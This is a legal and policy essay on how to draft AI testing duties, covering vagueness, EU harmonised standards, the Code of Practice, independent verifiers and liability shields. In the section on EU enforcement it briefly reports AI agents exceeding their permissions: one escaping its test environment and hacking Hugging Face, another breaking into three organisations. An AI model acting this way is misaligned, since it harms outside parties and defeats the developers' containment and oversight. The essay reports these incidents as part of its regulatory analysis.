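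The most useful recent ruling for a drafter is *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a children's privacy case. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act bans online businesses from using a child's data in a way that they know, or have reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being, with penalties of up to $7,500 for each affected child. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, kept this ban on hold because it was probably too vague. The state gave clear examples of harm, such as using data to connect a child with an abuser. The court replied that the hard cases were lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, and that the Act gave no guidance on them.

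Two of the state's other failed arguments are relevant to AI testing. The state said that "reason to know" protected businesses that were unaware of any harm, but the court answered that this can't help when it is unclear what the business has to know. The state also borrowed the meaning of children's "best interests" from family law, where a judge decides about one child on a full record, but a website has to decide in advance for millions of children. A drafter who borrows "state of the art" from pollution or product safety law may likewise find that its established meaning gives less guidance than expected.

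The same Act requires businesses to estimate users' ages with "a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks". The trial judge found that the vagueness challenge to this wording was unlikely to succeed, and the appeal over it concerned free speech. In this one statute, a flexible requirement of effort held up better against a vagueness challenge than an undefined category of harm. This suggests that "dangerous capabilities" may be more open to such a challenge than "state-of-the-art elicitation" in the open sample clause, since it arguably covers a model's ability to explain how to pick a lock.

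### How far the replies go

The lack of fair notice is the easier half of the objection to answer. The developers concerned are few, expert and well advised, and they often know more about elicitation than the regulator does. They can also remove some of the uncertainty by testing more. Doubling the token budget in the fixed sample clause would cost roughly another $71,000, which is very little compared with a possible fine of €600 million. Uncertainty can push developers into testing too much, but the excess would be small here. It would be larger if the extra testing took up scarce expert time or delayed a release.

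The objection about arbitrary enforcement is harder to answer, because advice and money don't protect a company that officials have singled out. Courts can review each fine, but they usually see only the case that the regulator chose to bring. Because the duty covers few developers, the regulator can provide a better remedy by examining all of them on the same schedule, with the same questions, and publishing its reasons when it fines one and not another.

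Replacing the open duty with a fixed mandate would largely solve both problems, but the mandate would soon go out of date. It makes more sense to keep the open duty and reduce its uncertainty wherever this can be done with little loss of safety.

### A drafting check

The table applies six checks to the open sample clause, which requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, "using at least state-of-the-art elicitation".

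| Check | Problem in the sample clause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | "The developer" could be a student who adapts a small model | Limit the duty to large developers, who can afford advice |
| Sanction | None stated, so a court can't tell how much precision the clause needs | Use capped civil fines, and specific orders for further tests |
| Mental element | A developer could be liable for missing a method it had no way of knowing about | Require knowledge, or negligent ignorance, of the method |
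| Available guidance | None | Require the regulator to publish and update examples of adequate methods |
| Advance rulings | None | Let developers submit a test plan and receive a reasoned answer |
| Grace period | A new method could bind developers as soon as it is published | Allow a fixed time before a new method becomes compulsory |

After *NetChoice*, the wording of the mental element matters. A ban on "knowingly failing to use state-of-the-art elicitation" would add little, because a developer might not know what counts as state of the art. Liability should instead depend on whether the developer knew, or should have known, about a particular method and the trials that supported it, which emails and research notes can prove.

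The length of the grace period is a compromise between fairness and safety. If the cost of an attack falls 13-fold a year, it falls by about a third in 60 days and by almost three quarters in six months. Sixty days is probably long enough for a large developer to try a published method.

A regulator that rules on test plans needs a deadline, or it could delay a release by not answering. Private assessors could take on some of this work. The California State Senate describes SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, as a voluntary framework under which independent organisations assess AI systems. A private assessment gives a developer less assurance than a ruling from the body that imposes the fines, unless the statute binds that body to the assessment.

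The redrafted clause borrows its size thresholds from California's SB 53 and its measures of harm from the FRONTIER bill:

> (1) This section applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.
>
> (2) Before releasing a new model, the developer must test whether it could materially help someone to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon or a cyberattack. The regulator may add other kinds of incident by regulation.
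>
> (3) The developer must use state-of-the-art elicitation on a version of the model without safeguards. A method is state of the art, whether or not other developers use it, if credible trials on comparable models show that it reveals substantially more ability than established methods, at a cost proportionate to the risk.
>
> (4) The developer need not use a method that became public less than 60 days before its final tests began, unless it had already used it.
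>
> (5) The regulator must publish examples of methods that satisfy subsection (3) and review them at least every six months. A stricter example applies only to tests that begin at least 60 days after its publication.
>
> (6) The developer may submit a test plan. The regulator must approve it or specify the necessary changes within 30 days, and must publish a summary of its reasons. The regulator may not fine a developer for using the methods in an approved plan if the developer gave accurate information and followed the plan.
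>
> (7) The regulator may fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly revenue if the developer failed to use a method that subsection (3) required, and knew of the method and the supporting trials or would have known of them with reasonable care.
>
> (8) The regulator may at any time order the developer to run further tests. The order must specify the version of the model, the tests, the amount of effort and the deadline. The regulator may fine a developer that disobeys the order up to the limit in subsection (7).

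Suppose researchers publish an effective new elicitation method on 1 March. A developer that begins its final tests on 15 April need not use it, because only 45 days have passed. A competitor that begins on 10 May must use it, because 70 days have passed. A third company that invented the method and had been using it since January must use it even for tests in March, so it can't keep its best technique for advertising and use a weaker one in its safety tests.

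The grace period leaves a gap, since an attacker can use the new method from the day it appears. If the danger is serious, the regulator can use subsection (8) to order the first developer to use the method in April. The developer then has notice of exactly what to do, and the order avoids the vagueness that made the order against LabMD unenforceable.

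## Linking a broad duty to detailed test methods

Under the redrafted clause, the regulator would publish examples of adequate test methods so developers have less to guess. European product law has used a more formal version of this since 1985. The law sets a broad goal, and a technical document describes one way to meet it. If a company follows the document, authorities assume it has met the goal unless they can show otherwise.

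### How a technical standard gains legal effect

Before 1985, European directives often contained the technical details. Governments usually had to agree on them unanimously, and some negotiations lasted ten years or more. In May 1985 the governments adopted a resolution on a "new approach", under which legislation would set only the essential requirements and leave the details to European standards bodies.

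Toy safety is a simple example:

1. The legislature sets the goal that toys for children under three must not have small parts that a child could choke on.
2. The European Commission asks a standards body to write a method. The resulting technical standard describes a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide, and no loose part of the toy may fit entirely inside it.
3. The Commission checks the document and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, which makes it a harmonised standard.
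4. A manufacturer whose toy passes the test gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the toy as meeting the goal unless someone shows that it doesn't.

If children choke on a part that is slightly too large for the cylinder, an authority can still take the toy off the market, but it has to rebut the presumption for that toy with evidence. If the test itself is inadequate, a member state or the European Parliament can object to the harmonised standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw its citation. After a withdrawal, no manufacturer can rely on the standard for new products.

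A manufacturer may also use a different method, but it must then prove that the toy is safe. In Kaplow's terms, the law sets a standard and an optional rule for meeting it. Companies can follow the rule for certainty or rely on the standard if they have a better method.

The same approach could work for model testing. Suppose a harmonised standard for hacking tests required 100 attempts at each task, with 50 million tokens per attempt, on a version of the model without safeguards. A developer that followed it would only have to produce its logs. If the Commission still thought the testing was too weak, it would have to explain why, for example because a broken tool had made most of the attempts worthless.

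A developer that preferred 20 well-chosen attempts would have to show that they revealed as much as the 100. It could run both methods on some of the tasks and compare the results. A large developer could easily afford the extra runs, but the expert time needed to design a convincing alternative would probably cost more than the runs.

### What the AI Act provides

Article 40 of the AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models. The presumption applies only "to the extent that" a harmonised standard covers the obligation in question, so a standard on hacking tests would not protect a developer whose biology tests were weak. Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards without undue delay.

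If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. Following these brings the same presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

Articles 55(2) and 56 add codes of practice. A provider of a model with systemic risk may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

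| Route | Who writes the method | Effect of following it | When a developer can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity | After the Commission cites it in the Official Journal |
| Common specification | The Commission | Presumption of conformity | After the Commission adopts it, if standardisation has failed |
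| Code of Practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office's help | Evidence of compliance, but no presumption | Now |
| The developer's own method | The developer | None until the developer shows that the method is adequate | Now |

Developers can't yet get the presumption for testing general-purpose models. The Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that the technical standards being developed focus on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties that depend on the standards.

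#### How much weaker the Code is

Samwald and colleagues wrote into the Code's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Following a harmonised standard isn't conclusive either, but it creates a presumption of compliance, so the Commission has to show that the testing fell short. A signatory to the Code can offer its adherence as evidence, but nothing in the Act requires the Commission to start by assuming that the signatory complied. Signing can still help later, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments in a code when it sets a fine.

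For testing, the loss is smaller than it sounds. A signatory promises "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation, so to benefit from any presumption it would first have to show that its elicitation was state of the art, which is the point in dispute. The value of a presumption depends on how detailed the underlying document is, so developers would gain very little certainty if the standards bodies copied the Code's wording into a harmonised standard.

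### Who has signed, and how enforcement has gone

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code of Practice's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Providers can show compliance in other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). However, Soder and Prović (*From Code to Compliance*, 2025) expected that those who did so might face more scrutiny, and thought this would make the Code the practical choice for most providers.

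The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, require safety measures, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the AI Office still prefers technical discussions with providers and may use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. It also says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code.

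The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The reported topics don't include token budgets or numbers of attempts, though limited access for outside evaluators can easily cause under-elicitation.

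Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received requests after their AI agents hacked into outside organisations. One of OpenAI's agents had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. One of Anthropic's models had gained access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Google disclosed a similar incident in September (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

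Some lawyers argue that such incidents are outside the Commission's authority because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This exemption is a real obstacle if an accident happens during a test and the developer never releases the model. It is a much weaker defence for a developer that releases a model after poor testing, because Article 55 applies from release and, under the Act's recitals, evaluations should take place before then. The Commission can therefore ask what testing the developer did, even though the exemption applied at the time.

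The steps reported so far are requests for information, not fines, so nobody knows how strictly the Commission will read "state of the art". Civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Fines could also come long after a test. Under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), any of six investigative steps would restart a five-year limitation period, up to a maximum of ten years. Signatories to the Code must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release, which should help them show what they did and what was known at the time.

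### Replaceable measures and lighter duties in the Code

The Code combines broad goals with detailed methods, most clearly in its security provisions. An appendix lists objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. For example, signatories must prevent unauthorised access to a model's weights in storage and transport, and the listed measure is encryption of at least 256-bit strength. A signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to the AI Office.

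For elicitation, however, the Code lists techniques, such as better tools and fine-tuning, but gives no quantities from which a developer could depart. A future version could set the objective of not cutting off long tasks and list a budget of 50 million tokens as the measure. A developer could then use a smaller budget if it showed that the score had stopped rising. That would give developers a definite number without making them spend computation on tests that don't benefit from it.

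#### Models similar to a safe one

The Code also lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must know the reference model well, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also either have been through a full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have reached the market before the chapter was published in July 2025.

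The new model must meet three conditions for each risk. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model more dangerous.

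A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators, give outside researchers free access to the model or publish a summary of its report. These exemptions save effort when a developer releases a smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already tested thoroughly. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

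Lightweight benchmarks can hide differences that stronger elicitation would reveal. Suppose two models each solve 30% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens, but with 50 million tokens the older one solves 35% and the newer one 55%. These figures are invented, but McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often make better use of large token budgets. The developer must allow a safety margin for measurement error but may not know how large it should be. A drafter who copies this shortcut should require at least one comparison at a large budget.

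Small increases can also add up. If each new model scores 2 points higher than its predecessor and then becomes the next reference model, the fifth new model scores 10 points higher than the original. The Code's other conditions may prevent this in obvious cases, but also comparing every model with the original would be safer.

The exemption for older models is harder to defend. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without the full assessment that the Code requires of newer ones. Some of those models may have had very little elicitation, and a comparison with a poorly tested model is weak evidence of safety.

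### Objections to relying on technical standards

#### Voluntary documents that become compulsory

A company that ignores a voluntary technical standard may be unable to sell its product. Fra.bo, an Italian manufacturer, sold copper pipe fittings in Germany with a certificate from the DVGW, the gas and water association. The DVGW then added a 3,000-hour test to its technical standard and cancelled the certificate when Fra.bo didn't put its fittings through it. German law presumed that certified fittings were compliant, and almost nobody bought any others. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that the DVGW, although a private body, had to respect the rules on free movement of goods because it in effect controlled access to the market.

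AI developers are in a better position than Fra.bo was, because they are much larger and their customers rarely ask which test method they used. Little harm is done if every developer feels obliged to follow a good method, since a fixed testing mandate would aim for the same result. The problem arises when developers follow a bad or outdated method because it is the safest choice legally. The right to use another method is therefore worth protecting, and a regulator can protect it by publishing the alternatives it has accepted.

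#### Industry influence

Companies have the most expertise and can afford to send staff to years of standards meetings. Soder and Prović observe that standards bodies usually allow limited public input and that participation fees can exclude smaller groups. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported that employees of companies and consultancies made up more than half of the committee writing the EU's technical standards for AI. When such a committee decides how many attempts a test for dangerous abilities must include, it could easily choose a number its members already meet.

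The usual reply is that the Commission has to check a standard before citing it. The Court of Justice strengthened this control in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed stone that swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it, and that it can therefore interpret the standard. One reason was that the Commission requests, supervises and publishes such standards.

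This control works only if the Commission has its own testers who can recognise a weak test. The Code's drafting process offers another remedy. Independent experts led the drafting and more than 1,000 participants contributed, so companies could argue for weaker wording but didn't decide on it. A standards body could set the few most important numbers the same way.

#### Delay

More control usually means more delay. Even the Code took eleven months, and a technical standard can take years to write, plus time for the Commission's checks. At Epoch AI's rate, a $1,000 test that took three years to write would simulate an attacker with only 46 cents to spend by the time anyone could use it.

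Delay in updating a test method does more damage once following the method gives developers a presumption of conformity. An outdated harmonised standard continues to protect them until the Commission withdraws the citation or rebuts the presumption in a particular case, whereas an outdated guide is only poor advice. A scheduled review would help, but a better safeguard is to standardise how developers choose the amount of testing effort instead of the amount itself. For example, the standard could require them to keep raising the token budget until two successive doublings add less than one point to the score. That rule would stay useful much longer than a limit of 50 million tokens.

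#### Public access

Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, so people have often had to pay to read texts with legal effect. Public.Resource.Org and another nonprofit asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused, citing copyright. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified releasing them. It reasoned that the standards are part of EU law and that companies may find it difficult or even impossible in practice to use another method.

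Open access to a test method would let independent researchers check whether it elicits a model's abilities well. The current tasks could stay secret in a separate document.

### Verifiers with approved methods

The FRONTIER bill, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, approves the assessor together with its methods. An organisation that wants to become an IVO has to submit a plan that describes:

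- the benchmarks and methods it will use
- how it will keep them up to date
- how it will have developers correct deficiencies
- the qualifications of its staff, and any subcontractors

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on this.

The IVO then applies the bill's broad test by judging whether the benefits of a very large developer's model outweigh its catastrophic risk. It has access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days.

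An unfavourable report doesn't automatically stop a release. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has 7 days to judge whether that is enough. The Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A favourable report doesn't give the developer a presumption of conformity either. The bill therefore relies more on the assessor's judgement than the EU does, but the legal consequences of that judgement are less certain.

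#### Losing a licence over obsolete methods

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if technology has made its methods obsolete. An IVO that still tested hacking with 2.5 million tokens per task would risk its whole business. This improves on the European arrangement, in which a standards body loses very little when its document goes out of date.

However, revoking a licence may be too severe a penalty to use. If only three IVOs had licences, revoking one could leave several developers without an assessor, so the Under Secretary might prefer to overlook some outdated methods. A power to suspend a licence for one subject, such as biological weapons, would be easier to use. The Under Secretary also needs a way to detect obsolete methods, perhaps by having government testers repeat a few assessments each year with newer ones. The bill already allows the Under Secretary to order an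 extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings.

An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer didn't make. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but may also encourage them to protect themselves with long lists of minor recommendations.

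#### Competition for clients

Each very large developer would choose its own IVO. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that a market would attract talented people from AI companies, insurers and government institutes, and that developers would avoid IVOs with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. IVOs could also change their methods without waiting for Congress. The idea draws on a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which governments set the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

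Developers may also avoid an IVO known for being strict. This part of the bill applies to very few companies, so each client would matter a great deal. If six developers used three IVOs, the average IVO would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income.

There is strong experimental evidence that this kind of dependence distorts results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants in this group reduced their pollution. An IVO's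 leniency would be harder to detect than a false pollution reading, because reasonable assessors can disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

King replies that an IVO would lose its licence for biased or careless work. The bill also requires rules on conflicts of interest and transparency about funding, and Congress's audit office would report every year on how independent the IVOs are. But the bill's express ban on payment that depends on the result covers only the annual auditors who check whether a developer follows its own framework. For IVOs, the bill leaves such rules to the Under Secretary. The threat of losing a licence also has to be the main deterrent, since the bill largely shields IVOs from lawsuits.

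The experiment in Gujarat suggests a simple amendment in which developers pay a fee into a central fund and the Under Secretary assigns each developer an IVO for a fixed period. This would remove some of the price competition that King wants, but IVOs could still compete for licences and more assignments based on how well repeat tests confirm their findings. King also proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within NIST, supply shared methods. If every IVO had to use these as a minimum, a developer would gain less by choosing the most lenient one.

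## What passing the required tests is worth in court

Suppose a developer runs every test the law requires and its model passes. After release, a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Researchers had already published an elicitation method that would have revealed the model's ability to do this, but the required tests didn't include it. The patient's family sues the developer. A legislature can decide in advance how much the passed tests should help the developer in this lawsuit, or leave that decision to the courts.

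The developer may have other defences, for example that the criminal, not the model, caused the death. The tests themselves can affect the claim in four ways.

| Effect of passing the tests | What the court does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Disregards them | Blasting with explosives, where American courts usually make the company pay however careful it was |
| Some evidence of care | Weighs them with everything else the developer did or failed to do | The usual American rule for negligence and defective products |
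| Rebuttable presumption | Assumes that the developer did enough unless the family shows otherwise | Texas law on products that meet federal safety standards |
| Full protection | Dismisses the claim | Michigan's former law on approved drugs |

A rebuttable presumption falls between a floor and a safe harbour, depending on what the family must show to overcome it. The EU's presumption of conformity concerns how authorities enforce product rules and doesn't decide whether a victim gets compensation.

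### The usual rule in American courts

The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises court-made law in its Restatements. Under section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a company that obeyed a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Under section 4 of the Restatement (Third) on products liability, a court should likewise consider a product's compliance with a safety regulation but may still find the product defective.

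Under Section 4, if a company broke the regulation, its product counts as defective with respect to the risk that the regulation addresses. Skipping a required test would therefore hurt a developer's defence far more than running the test could have helped it.

Following common industry practice doesn't guarantee a successful defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather forecasts that other tugs had heeded by going into harbour. Most tug owners didn't supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. A court could say the same of AI developers if they all made ten attempts per task when a hundred would have cost little more.

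Texas gives more weight to compliance. If a product met a mandatory federal safety standard that covered the risk in question, Texas courts presume the manufacturer isn't liable for its design. The victim can overcome the presumption by proving that the federal standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. In the hospital case, the family would have to show that the required tests were too weak, which is harder than showing that this developer should have done more.

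### When federal requirements displace state claims

In the United States, state law mostly governs compensation for injuries, but federal law overrides it where the two conflict, which lawyers call pre-emption. Two pairs of Supreme Court cases show that pre-emption can make meeting a federal minimum a safe harbour, even if Congress never wrote one.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the car should have had an airbag. Federal rules for that year required only some of each manufacturer's cars to have airbags or other automatic protection. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four because the government had deliberately sought a mix of devices, introduced gradually, and a duty to install airbags in every car would have defeated that plan. Under the federal statute, compliance did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, but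 the majority held that this clause did not allow a claim that conflicted with the plan.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned a passenger who died wearing a lap belt in the rear of a minivan. Federal rules had let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. This time the Court unanimously allowed the state claim, because the government had no particular interest in keeping the choice open and had only doubted that requiring the better belt would be worth the cost. The Court observed that if such a doubt were enough to displace state claims, almost every federal minimum would become a maximum.

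The second pair concerns products that the FDA approves. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. Congress had barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from the federal ones, and the Court held that these "requirements" include duties under negligence law, which blocked the patient's negligence claims. The FDA had approved the catheter after a full review, which takes about 1,200 hours on average, and the manufacturer couldn't change the design without permission. In a 1996 case, the Court had allowed claims over a device that went through a lighter review, which took about 20 hours on average.

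In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a musician's claim against a drug manufacturer even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. She had lost her forearm after a clinic injected the anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The Court reasoned that the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission, and that Congress had not expressly barred such claims over drugs, as it had for medical devices.

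An AI developer under a minimum testing rule is in much the same position as Mazda and Wyeth. It can make a 101st attempt or try a new elicitation method, so it can obey both the federal rule and a state duty to do more. Its position would change if a regulator deliberately let developers use different methods in order to learn which worked best. A developer could then cite *Geier* and argue that a state court should not penalise its choice. A drafter who wants the rule to be only a minimum should therefore state in the law that extra testing would not defeat any of its purposes.

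### Michigan's safe harbour for drugs

From 1996, Michigan had the strongest compliance defence for drugs of any American state. If the FDA approved a drug and its label, and the company sold it in that form, a court had to dismiss a claim that the drug was defective. The law made exceptions for companies that bribed officials or obtained approval by withholding information.

The exception for withheld information proved hard to use. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that state courts could not decide whether a company had misled the FDA, so plaintiffs could rely on the exception only if the agency itself had found fraud. Another federal appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left the conflict unresolved. A safe harbour for AI testing would probably need a similar exception, and it would be just as weak if it applied only when the regulator itself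 had found fraud.

The defence clearly affected compensation. After Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx over heart risks in 2004, Michigan's attorney general tried to recover what the state had spent on the drug for poor patients. A state appeals court held in 2011 that the law barred the claim. The economic benefits were less clear. Supporters had hoped the law would keep drug companies in Michigan, but Pfizer announced in 2007 that it would close its Ann Arbor research site, which employed about 2,100 people. Pfizer had other reasons to cut research spending, so the closure shows only that the defence was not enough to keep the site open. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

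It is very hard to tell whether drug companies became less careful. Michigan has about 3% of the US population, so a company that sells the same drug in every state would gain little by testing it less because of Michigan alone. A federal safe harbour for AI would cover the whole American market, so it could affect testing much more than Michigan's experience would show.

Vaccines offer better evidence for the other side. In 1986, Congress shielded vaccine manufacturers from most lawsuits and set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) found that this lowered vaccine prices without making vaccines less safe. It argues that an exemption can be efficient when a regulator already enforces a demanding level of safety. Vaccines, which go through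 long clinical trials, plausibly meet that condition, but no regulator yet enforces comparable testing for AI. Most proposed shields for AI developers also lack a fund for victims.

### The defence in the EU's product liability law

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent, and it covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury and for damage to private property, but a hospital could not use the directive to recover its own business losses.

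Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect is "due to compliance" with legal requirements. This defence covers cases where the law forced the manufacturer to make the product defective. For example, if a regulation required a certain flame retardant in children's pyjamas and the chemical turned out to be poisonous, the manufacturer could not legally have sold safer pyjamas.

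A minimum test almost never puts a developer in that position. A rule that requires 100 attempts doesn't forbid 200, so if the 100 attempts miss a danger, compliance didn't cause the developer to miss it. The defence might apply if a law prohibited a useful test, such as training a model on dangerous material to see how much it could learn. Even then, the developer would have to show that the ban caused the defect, and it could usually have tested another way or withheld the model.

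A developer is more likely to rely on another defence in Article 11, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, under the previous directive, that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced accessible at the time, whatever the industry's usual practice. In the hospital case, researchers had already published the stronger method, so the defence would probably fail. Member states may choose not to offer this defence.

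As in the United States, breaking a safety rule counts for more than obeying one. The court presumes that a product was defective if it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred, but treats compliance as only one factor to consider.

### Why a floor and liability work better together

Steven Shavell analysed the combination in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). In terms of AI testing, let *x* be what a developer spends on tests, *p*(*x*) the probability of a disaster and *h* the harm it would cause. The best amount of testing for society minimises

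*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

If only liability applies, the developer instead minimises

*x* + *q* *p*(*x*) min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that it has to pay if a disaster happens and *y* is the most it can pay. Because it may escape a lawsuit or go bankrupt, it tests too little. Regulation avoids this problem but has another. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company's activity is, so it has to set one requirement for all of them, which is too low for the most dangerous companies.

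Using both regulation and liability reduces each problem. The requirement makes companies take at least some care even if they could never pay for the damage, and liability gives the more dangerous ones a reason to do more. Shavell concludes that a regulator should therefore set the requirement lower when companies also face liability. If meeting the requirement ended liability, companies would only have to meet this lower level.

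*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) reaches a similar result from a different starting point. In its model, companies don't know how much care a court will demand, and some take too little as a result. A regulatory minimum can correct this, and the regulator should generally set it below the ideal level of care because liability still provides part of the incentive. The best economic argument for a safe harbour is that uncertainty may instead make companies take too much care, which a minimum can't correct.

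#### An invented example

Suppose a disaster would cause $2 billion of harm. After the required tests, a model has a 1% chance of causing one, so the expected harm is $20 million. An extra test costing $1 million would reveal a weakness that the developer could repair at no further cost, reducing the chance to 0.7% and the expected harm to $14 million. The extra test is worth running because it would prevent $6 million of expected harm.

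The regulator may still be right not to require the test. If only one model in ten has this weakness, requiring the test for all ten would cost $10 million and prevent $6 million of harm. But the developer may have seen odd results that suggest its model has the weakness. Whether it acts on them depends on how likely it is to have to pay damages if the disaster happens. The next table uses invented probabilities and includes a second test that also costs $1 million but prevents only $3 million of harm.

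| Effect of passing the required tests | Chance that the developer pays | Saved by the test that prevents $6 million of harm | Saved by the test that prevents $3 million of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | $4.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Some evidence of care | 50% | $3.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | 20% | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Full protection | 0% | $0 | $0 |

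If passing is only evidence of care, the developer finds either test worth running. With a presumption, it runs only the more valuable one, although society would gain $2 million from the other. With full protection, it runs neither, unless it has another reason to, such as its reputation. Extra testing may also improve the developer's chances in court, which the table leaves out. This would strengthen the incentive to test in every case except full protection.

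If the developer could pay at most $500 million and had a 50% chance of having to pay, the test that prevents $6 million of harm would save it only $0.75 million. It would then run the test only if the regulator required it.

### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 began in March 2025 as a safe harbour. Private organisations approved by California's attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), certification at the time of an injury would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

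The defence would also have protected companies that use certified AI. In the committee's example, a company buys a certified application for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer. The committee warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about a danger could make their conduct intentional. It also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their requirements. It said that SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, would have set a minimum standard for AI governance, whereas SB 813 set a maximum.

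Industry groups opposed the bill too, even though it offered AI companies near-total immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, and TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred to build on existing standards bodies. Developers evidently wanted to know what they had to do to qualify for immunity, and the bill left that unclear.

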